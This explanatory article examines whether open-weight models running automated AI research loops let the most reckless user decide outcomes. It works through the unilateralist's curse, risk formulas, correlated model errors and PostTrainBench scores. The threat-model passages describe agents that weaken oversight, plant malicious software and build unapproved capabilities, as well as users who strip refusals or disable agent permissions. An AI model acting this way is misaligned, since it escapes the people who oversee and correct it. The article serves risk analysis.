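# The unilateralist's curse and automated AI research with open models: does the most reckless actor decide?

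## The argument and the ideas behind it

The unilateralist's curse arises in groups where any single member can take a step that affects everyone. If each member decides alone, the group takes harmful steps more often than it should, even when all of them mean well, because the member who most overrates the step is the one who acts. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a working paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out this result, and the journal version was *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Some writers on AI now apply similar reasoning to AI models that anyone can download. They worry that once such models can do AI research by themselves, the most reckless person who runs one decides the outcome for everybody (the worst-actor argument).

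For example, someone might download a capable open model, rent a few processors by the hour, tell the model to improve another language model, and leave it running overnight. The first model changes the second model's training code, runs a short training, checks the score, and keeps or drops the change. It repeats this until morning, when someone first reads the log.

Much of this already exists. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees and now an independent researcher, published *autoresearch* (Karpathy 2026), a small program that has an AI agent (a system that edits files and runs commands on its own to finish a task) experiment on a small language model. The agent may change only one file, which holds the model's design and training procedure. Each training run lasts five minutes and is scored on how well the resulting model predicts text that it did not train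 on. One graphics processor can run about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred in a night. The human provides a page of instructions in ordinary language, and Karpathy advises the user to "disable all permissions" before starting, so that the agent does not stop to ask for approval.

Users reported modest gains. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that shortened training. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, they sped up training by 11%, by Karpathy's figure. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried the program on company data and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments overnight.

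In these examples, unlike the imagined case, the model doing the research was one that its maker could watch or cut off. The agents Karpathy suggests by name, Claude and Codex, run on closed models. When the chip maker NVIDIA wrote a guide to improving its own open models with the same method, its staff tested the guide with Codex and GPT-5.5. In the imagined case, a downloaded model does the research, and it takes evidence to tell whether that works well enough.

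### The curse itself

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg begin with an invented story in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a variant of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help others prepare defences, but it could also help someone build a devastating weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One member weighs the same considerations and disagrees. He mentions the finding at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

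Suppose that publication is harmful on balance, and that each scientist's estimate of its value is somewhat too high or too low. Even if these errors cancel on average, the highest estimate determines the outcome, because any one scientist can publish alone. The more scientists there are, the further the highest estimate tends to lie above the truth, so the chance that someone publishes rises with the size of the group. Economists call the same pattern in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the object is worth.

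Bostrom and colleagues assume that all members of the group want the common good and are as likely to overestimate a step's value as to underestimate it, so the curse doesn't depend on selfishness or a bias towards optimism. It does require that the step be harmful. If the step is good, a large group is an advantage, since only one person has to recognise its value and the overcautious cannot stop them. So the curse alone doesn't establish whether running an AI research loop is a bad idea. That judgement has to be made on other grounds, and people who invoke the curse sometimes skip it.

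Whether the step can be undone matters too. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, which had almost no wild ones. Many other people could have done the same and had not. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. If he could have removed the rabbits, the mistake would have caused him little more than some trouble. The curse is milder for reversible steps, where it leads to wasted effort and quarrels between people who keep undoing each other's work.

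Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a remedy, under which people acting for the common good in such a situation should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to offset the group's tendency to act too often. They might pool their information first, or require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting, reasoning that anyone who turns out to be alone in favour is probably wrong. They might also keep their own opinion but defer in practice to a law, a vote or some other common procedure.

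### What the AI version adds

A language model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that define its behaviour. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests to those servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel note in *Can open weight models ever be safe* that such models are not fully open source (developers often withhold the training data, for instance), but that users can train them further for almost any purpose, "from a customer service bot to an automated cyberattack."

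The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen its output and close a customer's account. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, a forum post from February 2026, concludes that none of these defences carries over to open models. Users can remove the refusals with further training, run the model on hardware they control, where no one else sees the output, and download it anonymously. If the developer later discovers that the model can do something alarming, it can stop distributing the file but cannot recall the copies people already have.

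Open weights therefore let someone act alone at two points. Any of several developers can release a model, and anyone who then has it can put it to a risky use. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population. One person might release the organism, and another might release the instructions for making it.

In the literature, an automated AI research loop is roughly a more general form of what Karpathy built. An AI system proposes changes to AI models or training code, tests them, keeps what works and repeats. Critics told Karpathy that little of this was new. Google, Microsoft and others have for years used AutoML, programs that search automatically for better model designs. Kahn explains that AutoML tends to vary designs at random or by a kind of artificial evolution, whereas a language-model agent can read research papers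 and form a hypothesis about what to try. Karpathy thinks the older methods are so much weaker that they are useless by comparison. He also expects all the leading laboratories to adopt loops like his, with swarms of agents tuning small models and passing the best ideas up to larger ones. He concedes that his own program had only 630 lines of code to manage, a tiny fraction of what a leading laboratory maintains.

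Recursive self-improvement is a further step, in which AI improves AI and each improved system is better at making the next improvement. Karpathy's program falls short of this because its agent works on a different, much smaller model and does not itself improve overnight. The loop would have to improve the system that does the research, or build its replacement. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University, traces decades of speculation about machines that improve themselves. It adds that AI systems are now an integral part of research at the leading companies, which some observers read as a sign that full automation is coming. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* lists the White House, the EU's AI Act and several prominent computer scientists among those who treat the prospect as a serious danger.

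Automated AI research is dangerous chiefly because it may weaken human control. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes how automation can weaken oversight inside a company, making accidents and sabotage harder to spot, and how an agent with goals of its own could plant malicious software in the company's systems and use its servers to build up capabilities that nobody approved. The worst case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes.

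An uncontrolled attempt is a run of the research loop in which no one is able or willing to check, limit or stop what it produces. It is easy to confuse with loss of control, but a good deal more has to happen before one leads to the other. Someone who leaves the loop running on rented processors while they sleep is making an uncontrolled attempt of a sort, at least until they wake. The result will almost certainly be a slightly better small model and a bill for the processors.

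### Five premises

Written out in full, the worst-actor argument has five premises.

1. Outsiders can run the loop. People outside the leading laboratories can use the open-weight model to do AI research that yields real gains, with the compute (the processing power for training, running and testing models) that they can get.
2. Many people have the model, and no one can recall it.
3. Some of them will run the loop without care, so that uncontrolled attempts take place.
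4. An uncontrolled attempt can do harm that other people cannot undo.
5. Other people can neither prevent that harm nor offset it, for example by cutting off the processors in time or by using stronger AI systems for defence.

If all five hold, the most reckless holder of the model decides the outcome for everyone, however careful the others are.

The conclusion that the most reckless actor decides depends on several assumptions, and it fails if any of them is false. If outsiders could not run the automated research loop, an open-weight model might still be dangerous, for example by helping hackers, but the danger would not come from automated research. If only a few known organisations held the model, or the developer could withdraw it, the familiar methods of supervising organisations would apply. If every user took proper care, wide access would produce much more research and little additional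 risk. If uncontrolled attempts always failed harmlessly, reckless actors would lose only their own money. And if other people could prevent or offset the harm, the most reckless actor would still decide that an attempt takes place, but others would determine its outcome.

A chain of premises like this can look stronger than it is. For illustration, a reader who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about 33%. That is far from certain, but still far too high to ignore if the harm is a loss of control. The premises also concern a particular model at a particular time, so their probabilities may differ between a model that runs on a laptop and one that needs a rack of specialised processors.

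The original model of the curse does not fit automated research exactly. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of an action does not depend on who takes it. This is roughly true of giving away a secret but not of running a research loop, because a laboratory that has someone reading the results and able to stop the loop is doing something different from a person who leaves one unattended. This difference makes matters worse than in the original model in one respect, since the people most likely to go ahead without care are also those whose attempts are most dangerous. It may also reduce the danger, because careless people may have less compute and less skill. The original model can't be used to work out which effect is larger.

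### Misjudgement and recklessness

People often confuse two claims about who the dangerous actor is. The original curse concerns honest misjudgement, as with the HIV scientist who wants what is best and gets it wrong. The worst-actor argument also includes people who never asked whether their run might harm anyone, people who asked but care more about something else, such as money or winning a race, and people who want to do harm. "Reckless" is a loose word for all of these, but the argument requires only that some such people exist.

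In a footnote to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues treat self-interested agents separately. They note that such an agent may do what is bad for everyone, either because an action that profits it can harm others or because it may overestimate the profit. Only the second reason resembles the curse. The first is a conflict of interest, which would remain even if the agent's estimates were perfect.

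A thousand holders of a model are more likely than ten to include someone who badly misjudges a risk, and more likely to include someone who does not care about it. This is probably why the two problems are so easily confused, but their remedies differ. If better evidence brought everyone's estimates close to the truth, honest people would stop taking harmful steps and the curse would almost disappear. Evidence does not restrain someone who wants the harm, and a clear demonstration that the loop is dangerous could even attract them. The principle of conformity likewise applies only to people who act out of concern for the common good. Careless users fall somewhere in between. They may never read a paper on the subject, but they might well leave a safety setting on if it were on by default and didn't inconvenience them.

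It is not always clear whether someone misjudged a risk or was careless about it. Austin's remark about the rabbits could have been an honest estimate that turned out wrong, or he may have given the matter little thought and wanted something to shoot. The difference hardly mattered for Australia, but it matters for preventing the next case, because some people can be persuaded by argument and others can only be stopped by denying them access, and anyone can already download an open-weight model.

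A series of forum posts that began in 2025 applied the argument to open models. The second, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't...*, criticizes the best-known forecasts of AI's next few years for concentrating on a few laboratories and governments. It argues that they overlook the far wider range of people who will hold open models, some of whom will deliberately give up control of their agents. The posts deal with loss of control and biological weapons in general, and the research loop is a special case of the same worry. Their writer counts open source among humanity's most important public goods. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, disputed the criticism in the comments. He gave the example of a terrorist group with a biological weapon and suggested, while saying that he was not confident, that by the time an open model was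 that capable, far stronger AI systems in other hands would probably find the group and shut it down. The writer replied in the February 2026 post that this assumes a worldwide surveillance system that nobody has built and that few AI leaders would openly support.

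## How to calculate the chance that someone goes ahead

Bostrom and colleagues model the unilateralist's curse with a short formula for the probability that at least one actor goes ahead, given any number of actors. Adding one term extends the formula to actors who are reckless rather than mistaken. We can then calculate when removing the most reckless actor would change the outcome and when it would make almost no difference.

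### One actor, then many

Suppose n actors can each take a step, such as starting an unattended research run with a downloaded model. The step has a true value V for the world, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Nobody knows V, so each actor relies on an estimate, which equals V plus a random error d. The errors are as likely to be positive as negative and are independent of one another. Every actor wants the common good and takes the step if their estimate is above zero.

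If V is negative, an actor wrongly goes ahead when the error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, that is, when d is greater than −V. For a true value of −1, the error has to exceed +1. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. The chance that one given actor goes ahead is then

p = 1 − F(−V)

and the chance that this actor holds back is 1 − p. Since the errors are independent, the chance that all n actors hold back is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one goes ahead is what remains:

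P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Bostrom and colleagues assume that people's errors in judging a step's value follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, so values are measured in units of roughly one typical error. A step with a true value of −1 does harm about equal to the size of a typical error, and a step of −3 does three times as much.

At a true value of −1, p is 0.159, so a single well-meaning actor takes the harmful step about one time in six. With two such actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 29%. Bostrom and colleagues say that the chance passes 50% with four actors, though it is actually 49.9%. With five actors it is 58%, and with twenty it is 97%.

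Among five actors the largest error averages about 1.16, so the most optimistic estimate of a step worth −1 is slightly above zero on average. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about voting. Under the theorem, a group's average judgement gets closer to the truth as the group grows, provided each member is right more often than not and their errors are unrelated. When any member can act alone, the outcome depends instead on the highest judgement, which moves further from the truth as the group grows.

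A group of actors is much less likely to miss a good step than to take a bad one. If the true value is +1, each actor has the same 0.159 chance of wrongly holding back, but the world loses the benefit only if all of them hold back. With five actors, that happens about once in 10,000 cases.

### What large numbers do to small probabilities

Open models raise the case of thousands of actors considering a step so bad that hardly anyone would misjudge it. If the step's true value is −3 and the actors' errors in estimating it are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an actor goes ahead only after overestimating the value by more than 3. The probability of such an error is 0.00135, or about one in 740. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is then 13% with 100 actors and 74% with 1,000.

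To keep the chance that any of a thousand actors goes ahead below 1%, each actor's chance must stay near p = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. Actors who go ahead whenever a step looks positive to them meet this limit only if its true value is about −4.3 or worse, which is so bad that hardly anyone could mistake it for a good step. For a step worth −1, they would have to hold back unless their estimate exceeded about 3.3. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best shared threshold for a less demanding aim, which is to get the most value on average from a mixture of good and bad steps. When the steps vary in value as much as the estimates vary in error, that threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. Their principle of conformity is based on this calculation, which requires each actor to have some idea of how many others there are.

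The number of actors, n, is hard to estimate for an open-weight model. It should count independent decisions. The number of downloads is no guide, because someone who downloaded the model to summarise their email isn't considering a research run and has a p of practically zero. But one person who reconsiders the question every few months may count as several actors, if each new look brings a new error. A plausible estimate of n might easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

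The shape of the error distribution also matters a great deal, and nobody has measured it for a question like this one. Bostrom and colleagues prove in their working paper that P approaches 1 as n grows, unless errors have an upper limit that is too small to make the step look worthwhile. For example, if a step is worth −3 and errors are spread evenly over a fixed range with a standard deviation of 1, the largest possible error is 1.73 and the risk is zero for any number of actors. With normal errors of the same standard deviation, the risk for a hundred actors is 13%. With a bell curve that has fatter tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, scaled to match), it is 50%. Ordinary disagreement among sensible people would look much the same in all three cases. The risk from a large crowd and a very bad step therefore depends almost entirely on how common extreme misjudgement is, which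 is hardest to estimate from a small sample.

A shared bias in people's judgement also changes p. Bostrom and colleagues note that optimism bias makes even a single actor dangerous, which is a separate problem from the curse. Pessimism bias lowers p, but a large number of actors can outweigh it. If everyone underestimates the value of a step worth −1 by 1 on average, p falls from 0.159 to 0.023, but the chance that at least one of twenty actors goes ahead is still 37%.

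### When errors move together

Multiplying the chances that each actor holds back works only if their errors are independent. At the opposite extreme, all actors make the same error, perhaps because they follow the same adviser. Then either all of them go ahead or none does, and the risk stays at p, which is 16% for a step worth −1, whether there are twenty actors or twenty thousand.

Real cases lie between these two. A simple way to describe them is to split each error into a part that everyone shares and a part that is the actor's own:

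d = √ρ × (shared part) + √(1 − ρ) × (private part)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two actors' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Once the shared part of the errors is fixed, the remaining parts are independent and the earlier formula applies. The overall risk is therefore the average of that formula's result over all the values the shared part might take. The table gives the results for normally distributed errors.

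| Correlation between errors | 20 actors, true value −1 | 1,000 actors, true value −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 17% |
| 0.77 | 45% | 5% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.1% |

Correlation between actors' errors lowers the risk considerably, and more so when there are many actors and when the step is very bad. The number of actors still matters, because even at a correlation of 0.77, a thousand actors are about forty times as likely as one to include somebody who goes ahead. A large shared error also leads many actors to take the step at the same time, which is worse than one actor doing so if the harm adds up or if someone has to contain it.

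People's errors are correlated for several reasons, one of which is public evidence. If an enthusiast reports hundreds of unattended experiments that sped up training and did no harm, everyone who reads the report becomes a little more confident. If the report is misleading, it misleads them all in the same direction, even if they have never met. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four meanings of "independent" and show that the right one depends on circumstances such as the evidence people share and how they influence one another.

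Another reason is that many of the people who might run a research loop will presumably ask an AI system whether it is safe, and these systems tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another set, which more models had answered, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so better advice may also be more uniform.

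Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market, which tests the formula directly. Up to twenty firms screen the same applicants, and each interviews the top quarter of its own ranking. If the firms ranked applicants independently at random, the probability that all twenty rejected an applicant would be (1 − 0.25)^20, or about 0.3%. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, all twenty rejected about 20% of applicants. The chance that at least one firm said yes therefore fell from over 99% to about 80%, roughly the same as for five or six independent firms. Some of this agreement is reasonable, because a poor applicant should do badly with every screener, so the simulation does not isolate shared error. It still shows how far the simple formula can overstate the chance of at least one "yes" when the deciders use similar tools.

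Forecasting gives a more direct measure of shared error. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 resolved questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters he cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is loose. Each error is the forecast minus an outcome of 0 or 1, so an event that surprised every forecaster counts as a shared error even if they all judged sensibly. Still, the correlation between the models is high enough that consulting three adds little to consulting one.

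Polling more models does not solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, reports that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. Condorcet's theorem assumes unrelated errors, but models trained on much the same text make related ones.

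AI models give similar estimates of the danger of AI. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question in an earlier survey, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The curse arises because the people with the most optimistic estimates go ahead, and hardly any models gave very optimistic estimates. Suppose people start a risky project whenever they put the danger below 1%. At least one researcher in twenty would go ahead, but almost none of the models would. A group of twenty independent researchers would therefore have at least a 64% chance of including someone who goes ahead.

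This seems to favour common advice only if the common answer is about right. Kauk thinks the models' figure plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, including published surveys, and is unlikely to be an independent judgement. If a similar average understated the danger of a particular research run, everyone who relied on it would make the same mistake.

It is also unclear how much people's judgement follows that of the models. Spiro looked for such an effect in forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, before and after the launch of ChatGPT, and found none once he allowed for both people and models moving towards the truth. His test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, and he notes that skilled forecasters are the people least likely to defer to a chatbot. The correlation might be higher among model users in general. But shared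 advice only correlates the judgements of people who take it, and the people who matter most to the worst-actor argument may not ask for it. The population may therefore consist of a large group whose errors are correlated, which behaves almost like one or a few actors, plus a number of people who judge independently and each count as a full actor.

### Actors who differ

Up to this point every actor has had the same p, and going ahead has been bad in itself. Neither assumption suits automated research. People differ in how likely they are to start an uncontrolled attempt, and most attempts will do no lasting harm. Give each actor i a probability p_i of trying and a probability q_i that a try does harm that nobody can undo, after allowing for whatever others do to stop it. The actor then causes such harm with probability p_i × q_i. If actors are independent, the chance that at least one of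 them does so is

P = 1 − the product of (1 − p_i × q_i) over all actors

The formula does not depend on why someone tries. p_i includes attempts that come from honest misjudgement, a refusal to think about the risk or a wish to do damage, so the formula covers recklessness as well as the unilateralist's curse in the strict sense. When the sum of the products is small, P is roughly equal to it, and each actor's share of the sum shows how much that actor contributes to P.

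As a simple example with invented numbers, let q be 1 for everyone, so that any attempt does irreversible harm. In one population, a thousand careful people each have a 0.0001 chance of trying, and one reckless person has a 0.5 chance. The total risk is 55%, but without the reckless person it is 9.5%. Here the most reckless person comes close to deciding the outcome, and finding that person matters more than improving everyone else's habits.

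In another population there are 10,000 people, each with a 0.0005 chance of trying. The chance that at least one of them tries is over 99%, and removing any one person leaves it above 99%. Nobody in this population is reckless by ordinary standards, since each would refrain 1,999 times out of 2,000. Bringing the risk below 10% by taking away access would mean cutting the population to about 210 people. Although one person's act would cause the harm, and news reports would call that person reckless, someone else would very probably have acted if that person had not.

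"Someone will do it" loosely describes both populations, and people who make the worst-actor argument do not always say which one they mean. You can tell the populations apart by calculating how far P falls when you remove the most dangerous actor.

Including q again changes who counts as dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are one laboratory and a thousand hobbyists. The laboratory has a 0.05 chance of making an uncontrolled attempt and, because it has a great deal of compute and skill, a 0.02 chance that the attempt does irreversible harm. Its overall chance of doing such harm is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Each hobbyist has a 0.9 chance of trying but only a 0.0001 chance that the attempt does such harm, so the overall chance is 0.00009. Each hobbyist is about eleven times less dangerous than the laboratory, despite being more reckless. Together, the thousand hobbyists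 have an 8.6% chance of doing irreversible harm, 86 times the laboratory's.

The result depends on the hobbyists' q, which is the hardest number to estimate. If it were one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the thousand hobbyists would contribute about 0.09%, slightly less than the laboratory. Watching a few hundred harmless runs can't distinguish between those two values.

The hobbyists' chances of causing harm aren't independent either, because they all use the same model. If it can't do serious damage on a hobbyist's hardware, it can't do so for any of them. Suppose the 0.0001 is an average over a 99% chance that the model is harmless in such hands and a 1% chance that it is dangerous, in which case each attempt has a 1% chance of doing irreversible harm. The average q is unchanged, but the total risk falls from 8.6% to about 1%. It is close to 1% because a thousand hobbyists would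 make the harm nearly certain if the model were dangerous. Someone who wanted to lower the risk would then do better to find out whether the model is dangerous, before release if possible, than to refine estimates of the number of hobbyists.

The same caution applies to p, because a news story about a successful run, or a tool that makes the loop easier to start, may raise everyone's chance of trying at once. The product formula is best applied to one fixed set of circumstances at a time, with the results then averaged according to how likely each set is.

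### Best shots, weakest links and free drivers

Economists studied related structures long before anyone applied them to AI. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, looked at how individual contributions to a public good (something everyone benefits from, whoever contributed) determine how much of it the community gets. The usual assumption was that contributions add up, but he considered two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest individual contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets the largest, as when there is a single overwhelming prize and any one person's effort might secure it.

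The unilateralist's curse has the best-shot form, except that the thing produced is harmful. One actor's decision to go ahead is enough, even if everyone else holds back. If restraint is treated as the thing supplied, the same situation has the weakest-link form, because safety depends on the least careful actor. Bostrom and colleagues also include the reverse case, where any one actor can spoil something good. In their example from Norse myth, the god Baldr may return from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses.

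Hirshleifer found that weakest-link goods are less underprovided than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods are more so. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer also found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can rely on the efforts of others, because a person who gives less than the others lowers the total. Hirshleifer used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each of them doing their duty.

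That probably doesn't ensure that all holders of a dangerous model will be careful, because Hirshleifer's contributors want the good and respond to what others give. In the two-person case, which Hirshleifer (1985) redrew in a correction to the earlier paper, neither person contributes more than the other, and they settle at the level that suits the less willing of the two. Someone who believes there is no danger has no reason to contribute care, and everyone else's care then achieves little. The best-shot result is relevant to defence, because if one laboratory can develop a protection that works for everyone, each may wait for another to pay for it.

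The weakest-link rule is also a limiting case. Hirshleifer's correction describes a family of rules between it and simple addition, which rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give each one a weight. If only the smallest contribution counts, the rule is weakest-link, and if all count equally, it is addition. Of the invented populations above, the one with a single reckless member is close to the weakest-link case. The crowd of 10,000 is closer to addition, because small risks from many people accumulate and no individual stands out.

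The free-driver problem is a closer parallel. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) developed it for geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Cutting greenhouse gases is expensive, so countries are tempted to free ride and let others pay. Geoengineering, by contrast, would cost roughly eight billion dollars a year by the estimate Weitzman cites, so a determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone, and the rest of the world would have to live with the temperature it chose.

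In his model each nation i has a preferred level of geoengineering, x_i. Any nation can add to the total at no cost, and no nation can take anything away. The outcome is then the largest of the preferred levels,

y = max(x_1, ..., x_n)

and Weitzman calls the nation that wants the most the dominant free driver. It alone gets what it wants. Every other nation suffers a loss for each unit above its own preference. To see how bad this can be, take five nations of equal size with preferred levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and let a unit too much hurt three times as much as a unit too little, the ratio that Weitzman tentatively suggests. Without any agreement the level is 10. The level that does the least total harm is 1, and at 10 the total harm is almost seven times as great.

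The nations in this model can disagree without any of them being mistaken. The one that wants 10 may understand the consequences perfectly but have different interests, perhaps because its harvests are failing. The free driver therefore differs from Bostrom's well-meaning optimist and is closer to someone who runs a research loop for money or to win a race. More information would not shrink the gap between 3 and 10, so Weitzman turns to a binding vote instead. The model also leaves out chance, so the nation that wants the most always gets it, whereas in the product formula the most reckless actor may never try, or may try and fail.

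How far the comparison with open models holds depends partly on Weitzman's condition that the act must be cheap for the person who does it. An overnight run on one graphics processor is cheap, but if a dangerous run needs thousands of processors, the only potential drivers are those who can pay for them. Armstrong (2016) makes the corresponding point about geoengineering in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. He argues that it would become almost certain if most cities could afford it, though he doubts that a city would defy the rest of the world.

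The other condition is that nobody can reverse what the driver does. Weitzman writes that if others could freely undo it, there would be anarchy and no definite outcome. He assumes that geoengineering is irreversible because it is difficult to counter. A bad research run on a home computer is easy to undo while its results stay on that computer, but much harder to undo once copies of the system it produced are running elsewhere.

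## How to check whether an outsider can run AI research with an open model

The worst-actor argument holds only if people outside the big laboratories can carry out a dangerous research run. That depends on what a downloaded model can do with a few rented processors. A research loop has five steps: choose a question, write the code, run the experiments, judge the results, and keep or discard each change. Open models are far better at some steps than at others, so it makes sense to test each step separately.

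In Karpathy's *autoresearch*, the agent does only part of the research, because Karpathy chose the question and wrote the test that scores each answer. About 3% of his agent's experiments produced a useful change. That rate is fine when an attempt takes five minutes on one processor, but it would be ruinously expensive if each attempt took a thousand processors for a week. The method therefore suits outsiders best on small models, where a failed attempt uses little compute.

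Other public loops automate more of the research process. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI published in 2024, produces a research paper from start to finish. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a demonstration, but also cites a 2025 evaluation by Tie and colleagues, which found that no such system completes the full cycle from understanding the literature to a validated result. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that post-trains a model with 30 billion parameters with no human in the loop. Post-training turns a model that merely continues text into a useful assistant. Once someone has decided what the model should get better at, people normally spend weeks proposing changes to the data and the training recipe, launching runs, reading scores and deciding what to keep.

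### Writing the code and running the experiments

PostTrainBench, the test that Rank and colleagues built, covers the middle of the loop. An agent gets a base model, meaning one that has had no post-training, and must raise that model's score on one benchmark. The 28 tasks combine four base models, of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters each, with seven benchmarks, which range from school arithmetic and competition mathematics to coding, science questions and health advice. For each task the agent has ten hours, one H100 (an NVIDIA data-centre processor) and an internet connection, but no starter code or training data. It may not train on the benchmark's own questions or hand in a different model. A second language model checks for violations, and a run that breaks the rules gets the base model's score.

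One of the published runs illustrates the work. Claude Opus 4.5 had to make the base version of Google's Gemma-3-4B better at writing short Python functions. At the start, the model solved none of 20 sample problems. Opus found public coding data, wrote a training script with a filter to keep test problems out, and began training on about 200,000 examples. It had underestimated how long this would take, and the first training run was only 38% complete when it hit a time limit after nearly six hours. Opus then cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a training run, and tracked down a missing configuration file that had stopped the trained model from loading. After a last round of training on 30,000 examples, the model solved 37% of the problems. The whole run took nine hours and twenty minutes, and the agent's own usage cost $4.62.

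The overall score is an average over all the tasks, with more weight on benchmarks where official post-training brings smaller gains. A point on the competition mathematics test counts about three times as much as one on the test of calling software functions. The base models score 7.5 before any post-training. The versions that their makers post-trained and published score 51.1, usually called the human baseline.

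In the results Rank and colleagues published in March 2026, open-weight models did badly. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, led with 23.2. The best open-weight agent, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 13.9, Kimi K2.5 scored 10.3, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 7.2, slightly below the untouched base models. The base models scored 18.1 when given a few solved examples in the prompt, with no training. So in March, an outsider with an open model would have done better by adding examples to the prompt than by running the research loop.

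Part of this comes from the scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and keeps track of a long session. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 with OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7 with the free OpenCode. The open-weight agents all ran on OpenCode, so their scores may understate what they can do. But Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well on OpenCode and on Anthropic's scaffold, which suggests that a strong enough model doesn't need a scaffold built for it.

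Scores rose quickly after that. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran several newer models on a later version of the benchmark and listed official results for others. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a 2026 newsletter article, gives separate figures for some of the same models. In *Import AI 468*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark reports the results of Locus, a system from the startup Intology that turns language models into research agents.

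| Agent | Weights | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, no training | | 7.5 | Rank and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 10.3 | Rank and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-35B | open | 13.1 | Gao and colleagues |
| GLM-5 | open | 13.9 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 23.2 | Rank and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 27.8 | Gao and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 29.5 | Gao and colleagues |
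| GLM-5.2 | open | 34.3 | *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* |
| Kimi K3 | open | 32.0 | Gao and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 33.8 | Gao and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | open | 36.4 | Gao and colleagues |
| Locus, running Claude Opus 5 | closed | 44.7 | Clark |
| Makers' own post-trained versions | | 51.1 | Rank and colleagues |

Small differences in this table mean very little. GLM-5.2 has two scores almost five points apart, and Claude Fable 5 has two scores eleven points apart, 30.7 in the newsletter article and 41.8 in Clark's account. Gao and colleagues set the open models to think as long as possible and the GPT models to a medium setting, gave all the models extra written guidance on how to run a training project, and stored useful datasets on the machine beforehand. These choices probably help the open models. Even so, the rise from about 14 in March to 30 or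 more is too large for the set-up to explain, and open-weight models now do this kind of work about as well as closed models did in the first half of 2026.

### What the scores mean for an outsider

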